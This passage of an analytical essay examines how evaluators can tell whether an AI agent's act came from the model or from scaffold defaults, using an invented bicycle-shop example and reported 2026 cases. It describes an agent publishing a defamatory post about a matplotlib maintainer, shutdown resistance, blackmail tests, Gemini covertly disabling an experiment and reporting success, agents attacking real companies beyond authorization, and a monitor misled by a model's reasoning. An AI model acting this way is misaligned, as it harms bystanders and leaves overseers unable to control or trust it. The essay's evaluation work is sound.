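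An agent can also change its own SOUL.md. According to a comment on Hacker News, an agent had to run a script to become a prophet of Crustafarianism, and the script rewrote its SOUL.md to say "You are an awakened agent." If so, the agent's later professions of faith would be poor evidence that it converted spontaneously. The decision to run the script would be more informative if an observer could find out whether the model or the owner made it.

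### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project required contributions to involve a human who understood the code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners.

The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and presented invented details as facts. It later posted an apology.

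That same week, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the agent as "autonomous enough" to answer the rejection with a blog post. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought it more than likely that no human had told it to do this. Schneier (2026) shared the story on his security blog in *Malicious AI*, and a reader objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

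Before the operator spoke, Shambaugh set out two possibilities. A person might have asked for the attack or written retaliation into the agent's personality file, or the agent might have attacked him by itself, perhaps after editing that file. He pointed out that OpenClaw's standard personality file, SOUL.md, already encourages an agent to have opinions, be resourceful, and update the file as it learns who it is.

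The agent's public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub is good evidence that no person was doing all the work by hand. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. But the record would look much the same if the operator had sent one short message telling the agent to retaliate, so it barely helps to establish whether the agent attacked on its own initiative or was told to.

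### What the operator disclosed

In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. Shambaugh reproduces the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to set up timers that checked GitHub for mentions, and to blog frequently about its work and its dealings with people there. The operator supervised the agent day to day with very short messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

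The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence in the statement seems to contradict this: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". But the sentences on either side are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

If the statement is true, standing instructions explain much of what the agent did. A timer probably brought the rejection to its attention, and it had orders to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so a post about this one was to be expected. The operator had also discouraged it from asking first. None of this explains why the post attacked Shambaugh's character, which is the choice whose source is worth identifying.

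The personality file made a combative reply more likely but did not prescribe one. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when right or let humans "bully or intimidate" it. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole", which a model could easily have taken as a reason not to publish the post. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

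Nobody has established who wrote the file's most combative lines. Some contain mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" But the operator, quoted in a Hacker News thread, could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and assumed the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook. This explanation suits the operator, and without earlier versions of the file it is only a guess.

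Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. That order seems reasonable, but the exact numbers are his own judgment. Part of his evidence is that the agent's posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones and had more spelling errors. This suggests that the operator didn't write the attack word for word, but it is little help in determining who chose the target.

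Li's study found that 54% of classifiable accounts on Moltbook posted irregularly. Shambaugh cites this figure as an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the site's activity, but many of those accounts could have been real agents with somebody prompting them.

The public still has no record of the operator's messages during those 59 hours, and no copy of SOUL.md known to date from the time of the attack. The operator switched between several models from different companies, so even if the model that wrote the post attacked Shambaugh unprompted, outsiders can't tell which one it was. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

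Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy matters less than people suppose, since easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whoever starts it. He is right as far as the person under attack is concerned, but someone deciding whether to run the same model needs to know whether the operator asked for the attack. If the operator did, the episode shows that the model wrote it on request, which is already a problem. If nobody asked, the model may also attack someone when its owner only wanted some bugs fixed.

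### How far outside evidence goes

An outsider can often show that software posted something, and sometimes that a public instruction changed what many agents did. A person can post through the same programming interface as an agent, so using that interface is weak evidence of automation. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* therefore combines three signs of automation: bursts of posts, repeated templates and automatic callback addresses. Even all three together would not rule out that a person told the agent what to post, since a brief private message need not leave any public trace.

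Outsiders can also check an agent's post against outside evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests checking whether an agent that complains about working on a cryptocurrency site is actually working on one. *Best Of Moltbook*, from the same blog, describes an agent's story that sounded invented until a Reddit comment its owner had written eight months earlier confirmed it. OpenClaw was only about two months old when the agent posted, so the agent had probably learned the story from its owner or from stored files. The comment supported the story but didn't show why the agent had decided to tell it.

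Even careful reconstructions from public traces go wrong. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), an outside study of agents that coordinated on somebody else's wiki, lists the claims it has withdrawn. Its first version inferred from a processor feature that the agents ran on server hardware, but some desktop processors have the same feature. A later version distinguishes an agent's last recorded activity from the end of its run, because only the activity is visible. The same caution applies to MJ Rathbun, whose GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account would look the same from outside if the agent had carried on under another name.

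## Testing whether the model or a default produced the act

An evaluator with access to the system can put the agent back in the same situation, change one thing and count how often the act happens again. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

Suppose a bicycle shop has an agent that looks after its inbox overnight. One morning the owner finds that it has sent a customer an apology and a $20 voucher, which nobody asked it to do. The log contains the text the model received that night but doesn't show which component sent the voucher. The evaluator restores a copy of the inbox and runs each of these setups 100 times. (The numbers are invented.)

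| Setup | Runs with a voucher, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 60 |
| Null agent that returns empty replies | 100 |
| Null agent that always replies "nothing to do" | 0 |
| Timer off | 0 |
| Stock apology off | 24 |
| Stock apology off, different model | 2 |
| Same model, different scaffold | 36 |
| Stock apology off, replay from the last logged input | 40 |
| Stock apology off, complaint already settled | 3 |

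### Listing the defaults and switching them off

The evaluator first lists everything that can start a run, act without the model, or add text to the model's input. In the shop's scaffold, an hourly timer starts the agent with a fixed prompt to deal with anything outstanding. If the scaffold can't read the model's reply, a fallback routine sends a stock apology with a voucher to the customer who has waited longest.

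The list should include people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a famous story in which OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

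People who write such a list tend to leave out whatever doesn't come to mind, as the mechanics did with their fault trees. Running a null agent, which takes no actions, helps because anything that still happens must come from the scaffold, the environment or a person. Its score also serves as a baseline, which researchers used to find a benchmark that gave credit for doing nothing.

The result depends on how the null agent replies. In the shop, a null agent that returns empty replies produces a voucher every time, because every empty reply triggers the stock apology. This proves that the scaffold can send a voucher by itself, but greatly overstates how often it does. A null agent that returns a valid "nothing to do" reply never triggers the fallback, so the test would have missed it. A null agent can also miss a default by never reaching the place where it fires. For example, a Minecraft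 bot with no model may stay in a field with no cows, where nothing triggers its hunting reflex. The evaluator can avoid this problem by replaying the real agent's recorded moves up to the point where the default could fire, then switching to the null agent.

The next test is ablation, which means switching off one default at a time. With the timer off, the shop's agent sends no vouchers, so the timer is a necessary trigger. But the agent does nothing at all at night without the timer, so this result doesn't show whether the model or a default chose the voucher. Switching off the stock apology is more useful because it cuts the voucher rate from 60 to 24. This fallback therefore probably accounts for about 36 vouchers, and the model for the rest.

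Ablation can mislead when either of two defaults can produce the same act, because the act still occurs when only one is switched off. The evaluator should then switch off both. Removing a default can also change what the model does. MINDcraft lists the active modes in the model's prompt, so turning one off changes the prompt, and without the self-defense mode the model may start ordering attacks that it would otherwise have left to the software.

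### Swapping the model, then the scaffold

When the evaluator puts a different model in the shop's scaffold, that model gives away only 2 vouchers. The prompt and the inbox don't push every model toward vouchers, so the original model's choice is evidence about that model. If the second model had also given away 24, the evaluator would look for a cause in what the two share, such as the standing prompt. But a matching result wouldn't excuse either model, because they may share a fault from similar training.

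A low rate can also mean that the second model couldn't use the voucher tool. *SchemeArena* (2026) addresses this problem in tests for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. It separately measures whether agents scheme on their own and whether they can scheme with guidance. It also uses GPT-4o to simulate the tools' output for every agent, so that a change in an outside service isn't mistaken for a difference between agents.

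Keeping the model and changing the scaffold is the hardest swap to interpret, because a new scaffold usually changes the prompt, tools, memory and error handling all at once. If the act disappears, any of these could be the reason. In the shop, the rate rises from 24% to 36%, more likely because the new scaffold can read nearly all the model's replies than because it encourages generosity. The old scaffold failed to read a reply in 36 runs, and the model issued a voucher in 24 of the other 64, or 38%. With 100 runs per setup, a gap of ten points can also easily be due to chance.

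### Replaying the step before the act

Full runs show what the agent usually does, but the owner wants to know what happened on one night. The evaluator can feed the model the last input before the voucher again, because the log contains it. The model issues a voucher in 40 replays and gives an unreadable reply, which would have triggered the fallback's stock apology, in 5. The probability that the model issued this voucher is therefore about 89% (40 out of 45). In the full runs, the fallback issued more vouchers than the model (36 versus 24), because most unreadable replies came early, before the model had opened the complaint. By the last input that night, the model had already opened it.

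Replays also show whether a single run was typical. In a 2026 security test that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model broke into another organization's system, recognized a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An observer who saw only the original run might give the model too much credit for good judgment.

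The main weakness of a replay is that it starts from a history the model has already written. In another run, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems Claude Mythos 5 was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came after the reminder. A replay therefore measures what a model does once it has reached a given point, and the evaluator has to run the model from the beginning to find out how often it gets there.

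### Making the explanations predict different acts

An evaluator who has shown that the model chose an act may still not know why. The last test is to change the situation, for example by filling the Minecraft bot's chest with beef, so that each explanation predicts a different result. The shop's voucher rate drops from 24 to 3 when the complaint is already settled. This suggests that the model gives vouchers to make up for bad service rather than out of a habit of ending every apology with one.

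Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* applies this method to a well-known experiment by Palisade Research, a safety group. Palisade gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like an attempt to survive.

Google DeepMind built a similar test for its Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, accepting the shutdown, in only 7% of runs. This rose to 84% when the first message included a warning that a shutdown might come and an instruction to allow it. When the message explicitly put allowing the shutdown above everything else, compliance reached 100%.

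Two more versions tested the survival explanation. In one, the researchers kept the clear instructions but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. In the other, they restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after Gemini had submitted its answers. If Gemini were trying to survive, it should have resisted at least sometimes in both versions, but if it were only trying to finish its work, it had no reason to resist in either. Gemini complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

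This is good evidence that the unfinished task caused the resistance, with three caveats. Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but Google DeepMind counted any other action as non-compliance, even a brief look at the files, so the other 93% weren't necessarily sabotage. The clearest message changed two things at once. It set the priority, and it also told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini sometimes treated stopping as the way to comply. Finally, a model that resisted once in 500 runs on average would have about a one in seven chance of complying in all of 1,000 runs.

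A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's write-up objected that explicit instructions may override a line of reasoning without removing it. The model could still reason that a shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, but give an explicit order more weight. A reply held that a narrower explanation is enough to account for the results, namely that the shutdown would have stopped the model's task. Both sides attribute the resistance to the model's effort to finish its task. They disagree about how widely the same reasoning would apply in other situations, and this experiment can't settle that.

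The placement of an instruction can also affect a model's behavior. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. An evaluator who means to change only the scaffold may therefore change the result by moving a sentence from one to the other.

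### Why asking the agent is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it did something takes little effort, and the answer may suggest what to test. But the answer can be as unreliable as ChatGPT's "Yes, I did!" If the shop's scaffold had sent the stock apology under the agent's name, the model would probably still give reasons for apologizing, even though it hadn't chosen to.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Anthropic paused recorded runs of its security tests and inserted questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website, and when Anthropic asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary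 question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the exchange as a private note.

A model's confessions are no more reliable than its denials. Anthropic told the internal research model that it had explained away the evidence that its surroundings were real, and asked whether this was biased. The model at least partly agreed in every reply. The question invites agreement, so a useful control would be to ask the same question about a run with no sign of bias.

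### What visible reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is better evidence than a later explanation because the model may have used it to decide what to do. If the shop's model wrote that the customer had waited nine days and deserved a voucher, and then issued one, the evaluator has a possible aim for the act and a good reason to rule out the fallback.

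The reasoning may still leave out what influenced the model's choice. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the right answers to exam questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases.

To test whether written reasoning steers an agent, Rao, in an AI-assisted essay, suggests editing the agent's narration while keeping everything else roughly the same. If the agent's later actions change, the narration had some influence on them. Anthropic ran a version of this test on its internal research model, at the point where the model had stopped its attack. The model backed off in every replay when a sentence in its reasoning stated that the situation was real, in none when the sentence stated that it was simulated, and in 14% when the sentence was neutral, so adding text may have had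 a small effect by itself.

Mythos 5, by contrast, went ahead in about 45% of replays whether or not Anthropic added evidence that it was on the real internet. The added evidence did raise the share of replays in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. Its remarks about what was real therefore did not reliably indicate why it acted.

Reading a model's reasoning can make a reviewer less accurate. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no harm was possible. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. An evaluator could likewise judge the actions before reading the agent's account of them.

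### The dispute over tests for scheming

These problems are central to a dispute over whether safety tests have caught models scheming. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, without counting how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

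Summerfield and colleagues think many scheming studies have similar faults. Some lack a control to rule out a more ordinary explanation. In a study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. Models that were just following instructions would do the same. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept that study's main finding about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

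Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that lead the model toward the bad act. In a 2025 Anthropic test, a model read about an employee's affair in company emails and used it for blackmail. The scenario put heavy pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. They suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then give it evidence that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers over a shutdown, the shutdown result is alarming only because of its story.

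The researchers who ran the blackmail test accept that it is unrealistic and that they deliberately removed the milder options. They defend it as a stress test, arguing that safety training should prevent blackmail even in a contrived situation. Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, so a single case is enough to show that the training failed. The possibility that the model was only continuing what looked like fiction does little to excuse the result, because people don't want a model that blackmails someone whenever its surroundings resemble a story. The researchers see extreme scenarios as a starting point in the search for more realistic ones.

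This defense justifies running the tests, but not every conclusion people draw from them. One case of blackmail shows that a model can choose it under pressure. Estimating how often it would do so in an office requires rates from ordinary situations, and saying what it was trying to achieve requires the kind of variation Google DeepMind used. Summerfield and colleagues similarly argue that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out could be making a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would suggest cheating.

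### The 2026 follow-up

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Anthropic's blackmail study, answers some of this criticism. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, published the transcripts and separated open disobedience from secret sabotage. To judge why a model acted, they looked at what it seemed to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how changes to the scenario affected its behavior.

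In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company. The project lead had overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini reasoned that open resistance would fail and wrote that the key was "to intervene subtly". It then secretly disabled the experiment and reported success. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Only one of the 11 other models in the same scenario hid an intervention, and it did so once.

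The scenario supplied the objections in a message history that presented them as Gemini's own, so the run is weak evidence that Gemini would object to such an experiment without prompting. Gemini's secrecy is stronger evidence about the model, because most of the other models sometimes intervened too but nearly always told the team. Lynch and colleagues caution that they developed the scenario partly by trying it out on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody had searched as hard for its weak points. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The sample is small too, since a model that sabotages 14% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of not doing so in 20 runs.

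The follow-up also has the kind of lapse that Summerfield and colleagues warn about. Its introduction states as fact that the agent MJ Rathbun attacked the matplotlib maintainer to make him reverse his decision. Public evidence doesn't establish that the agent had this aim, and the introduction doesn't mention the operator's personality file or instructions.

### When a faulty test explains only part of the act

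In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies on the internet. Each test's setup was flawed, but blaming the tests and concluding that the models had only done as they were told can be the second of the two errors, excusing a choice as a default.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some prompts contained an error that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents also took such actions in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't be the whole cause.

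Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions across its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. This comparison is only a rough version of a model swap, because most of the 17 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and so aren't independent evidence. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

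Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs of tests built by an outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. In a later assessment, updated in September, Anthropic found biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

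Replays of Opus 4.7 show how to test this. The model acted on the real company's system in about 69% of unchanged replays. The rate was 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the company was real, which fits the model's statements that it knew. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note in the user's message cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was therefore not set on attacking the company regardless of what it was told. It assumed it had permission and questioned this in only 1.5% of replays. The open connection made the attack possible, but the model was responsible for not checking whether it had permission.

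The evidence against Mythos 5 is stronger. It continued despite clearer signs that it was on the real internet, though it stopped when told so unambiguously. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 and other models the same history from the faulty environment, up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of replays.

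One of Anthropic's comparisons is less convincing because it partly reflects a difference in prompting. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself and asked directly whether it was real, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgment in only 1% of cases. But nobody had asked it the question, and in 27% of cases it didn't address it. Asking explains some of the gap, though the model also called 72% of the evidence part of the simulation.

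In other cases, the setup deserves more of the blame. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it could no longer complete its task and tried to quit, but the command failed because of an error in the test software. The model tried to quit seven more times. Anthropic also replayed the internal research model's run from the point where its assigned target had shut down, with instructions that offered a way to end the task without penalty. The model quit within four turns in every replay. These results don't excuse what the models did to outsiders afterwards, but they weaken the impression that nothing could have made the models stop.

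Anthropic investigated its own models and used other models to classify many of the results. Still, its revised conclusion is less flattering than its first one, which makes it more credible. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### The skeptics' reading

Skeptics think talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the responsibility of the people involved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She compares the incidents to an old problem in machine learning, in which a system reaches its goal by an unintended shortcut. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, disagrees in the same article. He argues that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorized, and that developers have strong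 commercial reasons to prevent this but still can't.

The essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* makes the skeptical case about a third incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and left the agents a path to the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The essay also warns against assuming that the roughly 1,200 agents involved reached the same decision independently. About 95% of them were copies of one model, so their number is weak evidence of how other models would behave.

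These facts explain why the agents looked for a way around the task, but not why they went ahead after recognizing that the attack was out of bounds. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident over six days at OpenAI. They found that agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". That finding relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning and shares its weaknesses, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents thought the attack was part of the exercise.

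Much of the disagreement disappears when the question of who started a run is separated from the question of who chose its targets. People started each run and set its goal, and Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. Rao similarly distinguishes inventing a goal, which nobody has shown the OpenAI agents did, from planning how to reach one, which they clearly did. Mitchell is right that the agents were doing what people had built them to do, in that they were trying to solve a security challenge. But nobody had chosen those targets for them, and other models in the same position often stopped.

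The skeptics' point about human decisions also applies to the models' dispositions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on impossible tasks with rewards for accepting failure. Employees found the version without this training much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the training a mistake that probably made the model less safe. People therefore share responsibility for the biased reasoning, but anyone deciding whether to run Mythos 5 still has to treat that bias as a property of the model.

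## What developers should disclose and what logs should record

The evaluator in the bicycle shop example ran 900 tests and could still conclude only that the model had probably issued the voucher. The shop's software provider could have spared the evaluator most of that work by listing its defaults in advance and adding one field to its log.

Developers should disclose the list of default behaviors before the agent is tested. If a developer first mentions a default after the agent has done something embarrassing, outsiders can't tell whether it is an explanation or an excuse. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, could not say when the most combative lines had entered the agent's personality file. A dated list would also show which version of the software it describes.

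### A list of defaults

The list needs an entry for every rule that can start a run, change what the model reads, act without the model or end a run. This is what it might look like for the shop's agent, with some invented defaults added to the two from the earlier example:

| Default | Condition that fires it | What it does | Does the model know? | Can the owner switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
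| Timer | Every hour | Starts a run with a fixed prompt to deal with anything outstanding | It sees the prompt, but not that a timer sent it | Yes |
| Trimming | Input longer than 50,000 tokens | Cuts the oldest messages | No | No, but the owner can raise the limit |
| Backup model | No answer from the main model within 30 seconds | Sends the same input to a smaller model | No | Yes |
| Stock apology | The scaffold can't read the model's reply | Sends an apology and a $20 voucher to the customer who has waited longest | No | Yes |
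| Step limit | 40 model calls in one run | Ends the run and marks it "complete" | No | No, but the owner can raise the limit |

Anyone who reads this table before the test will know that a formatting error can cost the shop $20 and that they shouldn't treat "complete" as the model's own claim. The fourth column helps readers interpret what the model says later. Because the model is not told about the stock apology, any reasons it gives for sending one are guesses.

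The list would be more useful if it included how often each default fires, which usually only the developer can measure. The rate depends on the model and the inbox, so the developer should also explain how they measured it.

To make the list, the developer should search the code for every place that can call a tool or add text to the model's input, rather than rely on memory. The developer should then check the list with a null agent. The list should also name any staff who can send messages under the agent's name.

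Some defaults are easy to overlook because they look like good habits. Shapira and colleagues describe one in OpenClaw, which automatically prompts the agent to save important information before the software compresses the agent's context. Someone who sees the agent writing notes to itself might think it had decided to reflect on its work.

### What developers publish now

No published survey of agents collects a list like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) comes closest. It documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each, including what needs a user's approval and how users can monitor and stop a run. None of the fields covers what the software does when the model fails to give a usable answer.

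Even the existing questions often have no public answer. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation. They distinguish "none found", meaning no public information, from "none", meaning confirmed absence. A list of defaults should do the same, since a blank next to "backup model" could mean that there isn't one or that nobody checked. The index also relies on documentation rather than experiments or code, so it could miss an undocumented fallback.

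Agents vary widely in what they show users during a run. Ten of the 30 agents show their reasoning and detailed traces of their actions. Another six show only summarized reasoning, without detailed records of tool use, which makes it hard to notice an action that the model never requested. Some business agents start by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, also selects the model automatically, so its users may not know which model they are judging. Bystanders get even less information, because 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

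System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, rarely fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they say only two agents have one, and their entry for Claude Code refers to the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. A card that covers only the model can be accurate and still omit the timer, the trimming and the stock apology.

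Disclosure about the models themselves may be getting worse. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the new questions and companies added to the index in 2025.

Benchmark reports sometimes disclose more. MineCEraft, a Minecraft building test, lists the nine optional behaviors it turned off, and the Vending-Bench paper prints the message that kept its agents going. Without that message, readers could not have known why Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept writing. But researchers choose what to include, and the Vending-Bench paper gives no score for an agent that does nothing.

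### What a log should record

A typical log entry for the voucher might look like this:

`02:00:41 agent sent apology and $20 voucher to customer 118 (OK)`

The word "agent" could refer to the main model, the backup model or the stock apology. "OK" could mean that the email went out or only that the program didn't crash. Here is the same event with a proper record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 2:00:41 a.m., run 5127, step 4 |
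| Trigger | Hourly timer, 2:00:00 a.m. |
| Source | Fallback routine "stock apology", version 1.3 |
| Recipient and wording | Both preset: longest-waiting customer, stock text |
| Model version | Main model requested, main model answered (with the exact version of each) |
| Exact input | Full copy in file 5127-4 |
| Model's output | An email asking the customer for a photo of the damaged wheel, with a bracket missing from the command |
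| Alternatives rejected | The model's email, which the scaffold could not read |
| Human intervention | None during the run; the owner last edited the standing prompt on February 27 |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message at 2:00:42 a.m. |

This record shows that the model was trying to ask for a photo, so the evaluator's best guess was wrong. The replays gave an 89% probability that the model had issued the voucher. That was a reasonable estimate, but such estimates are wrong about one time in nine. If the model had issued the voucher, the source field would name the model, and the output would contain a readable command to send the voucher.

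The source field names the component that chose the action. It has to be separate from the trigger field so that the log can record both the trigger, such as "timer", and the source, such as "stock apology". It also needs an "unknown" option, because if the software enters "model" whenever the source is unknown, the log itself contains a hidden default.

Some acts have more than one source. In MINDcraft, for example, the model may ask for wood while the software chooses which block to collect. The record should therefore list the source of the target separately, as the entry for the recipient does here.

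The model's exact input matters because it can differ from the conversation a person remembers. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher named Yue who let an OpenClaw agent sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent commands to stop. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her original instruction. A log of the model's input would show that the instruction was missing and whether her commands to stop reached the model.

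Rejected alternatives are the hardest part to record. Software can store a reply it discarded, the tools that were available and the other branches of a rule. It can't record options that a model considered but didn't write down. If the model mentions alternatives in its reasoning, the log should include that text as part of the model's output, not as an established fact about how it chose.

For the same reason, the record has no field for the model's aim. Anyone filling it in would rely on the model's account of itself or the developer's opinion. An investigator can get better evidence by replaying the stored input with one detail changed.

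Approvals are a form of human intervention that is easy to overrate. Huang points out that a record could show 47 approvals from a user without showing where the approved steps were leading. The log should store what the person saw when they approved each step. The shop's owner, for example, did not approve the voucher if it wasn't on the screen when they approved "reply to customer".

### How existing rules compare

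None of the main rules and standards has a dedicated field for recording which part of an AI agent chose an action, though some come close.

Cars have the most specific requirements. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on certain roads while the driver stays ready to take over. Its original 2021 text, reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, requires a recorder that logs when the system turns on or off. If the driver turned it off, the recorder logs whether they used the off switch, steering wheel, accelerator or brake. It also logs each demand for the driver to take over and the reason, such as a system failure or an unbuckled driver. It logs collisions, emergency maneuvers and minimum risk maneuvers as separate events.

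This kind of recorder separates the driver's actions from the system's and shows when a fallback ran, but not what the software had detected. In the Cruise robotaxi, it would have logged a collision and then a maneuver, but not the mistaken "side impact" reading that connected them. The gap partly reflects the recorder's purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a UN working party agreed that investigators could use the data to decide liability but that this was not the main goal.

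The approval tests in Regulation 157 check that the driving system can be activated only if the recorder is working. A similar safeguard would be worth adding to an agent's scaffold, so that it starts a run only if it can write to its log.

The rules for cars have kept developing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators discussed extra recorder entries for lane changes while preparing the amendments to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* that took effect in January 2023. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules for automated driving systems in general also require a data recorder in every vehicle. These rules became Regulation No. 185, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that late edits changed its fallback requirements and recording provisions.

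Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that the data for these newer recorders should serve both safety monitoring and incident investigation. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarizes UN recommendations to log fallback responses and continuous data from the car's sensors around the time of a collision. A recorder that followed this advice would give an investigator a much better chance of finding a false reading.

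In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka similarly argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. An investigator could then compare what the robot detected with what it did. Whether the investigator could also tell a fallback from an ordinary decision would depend on which internal states the designer chose to store.

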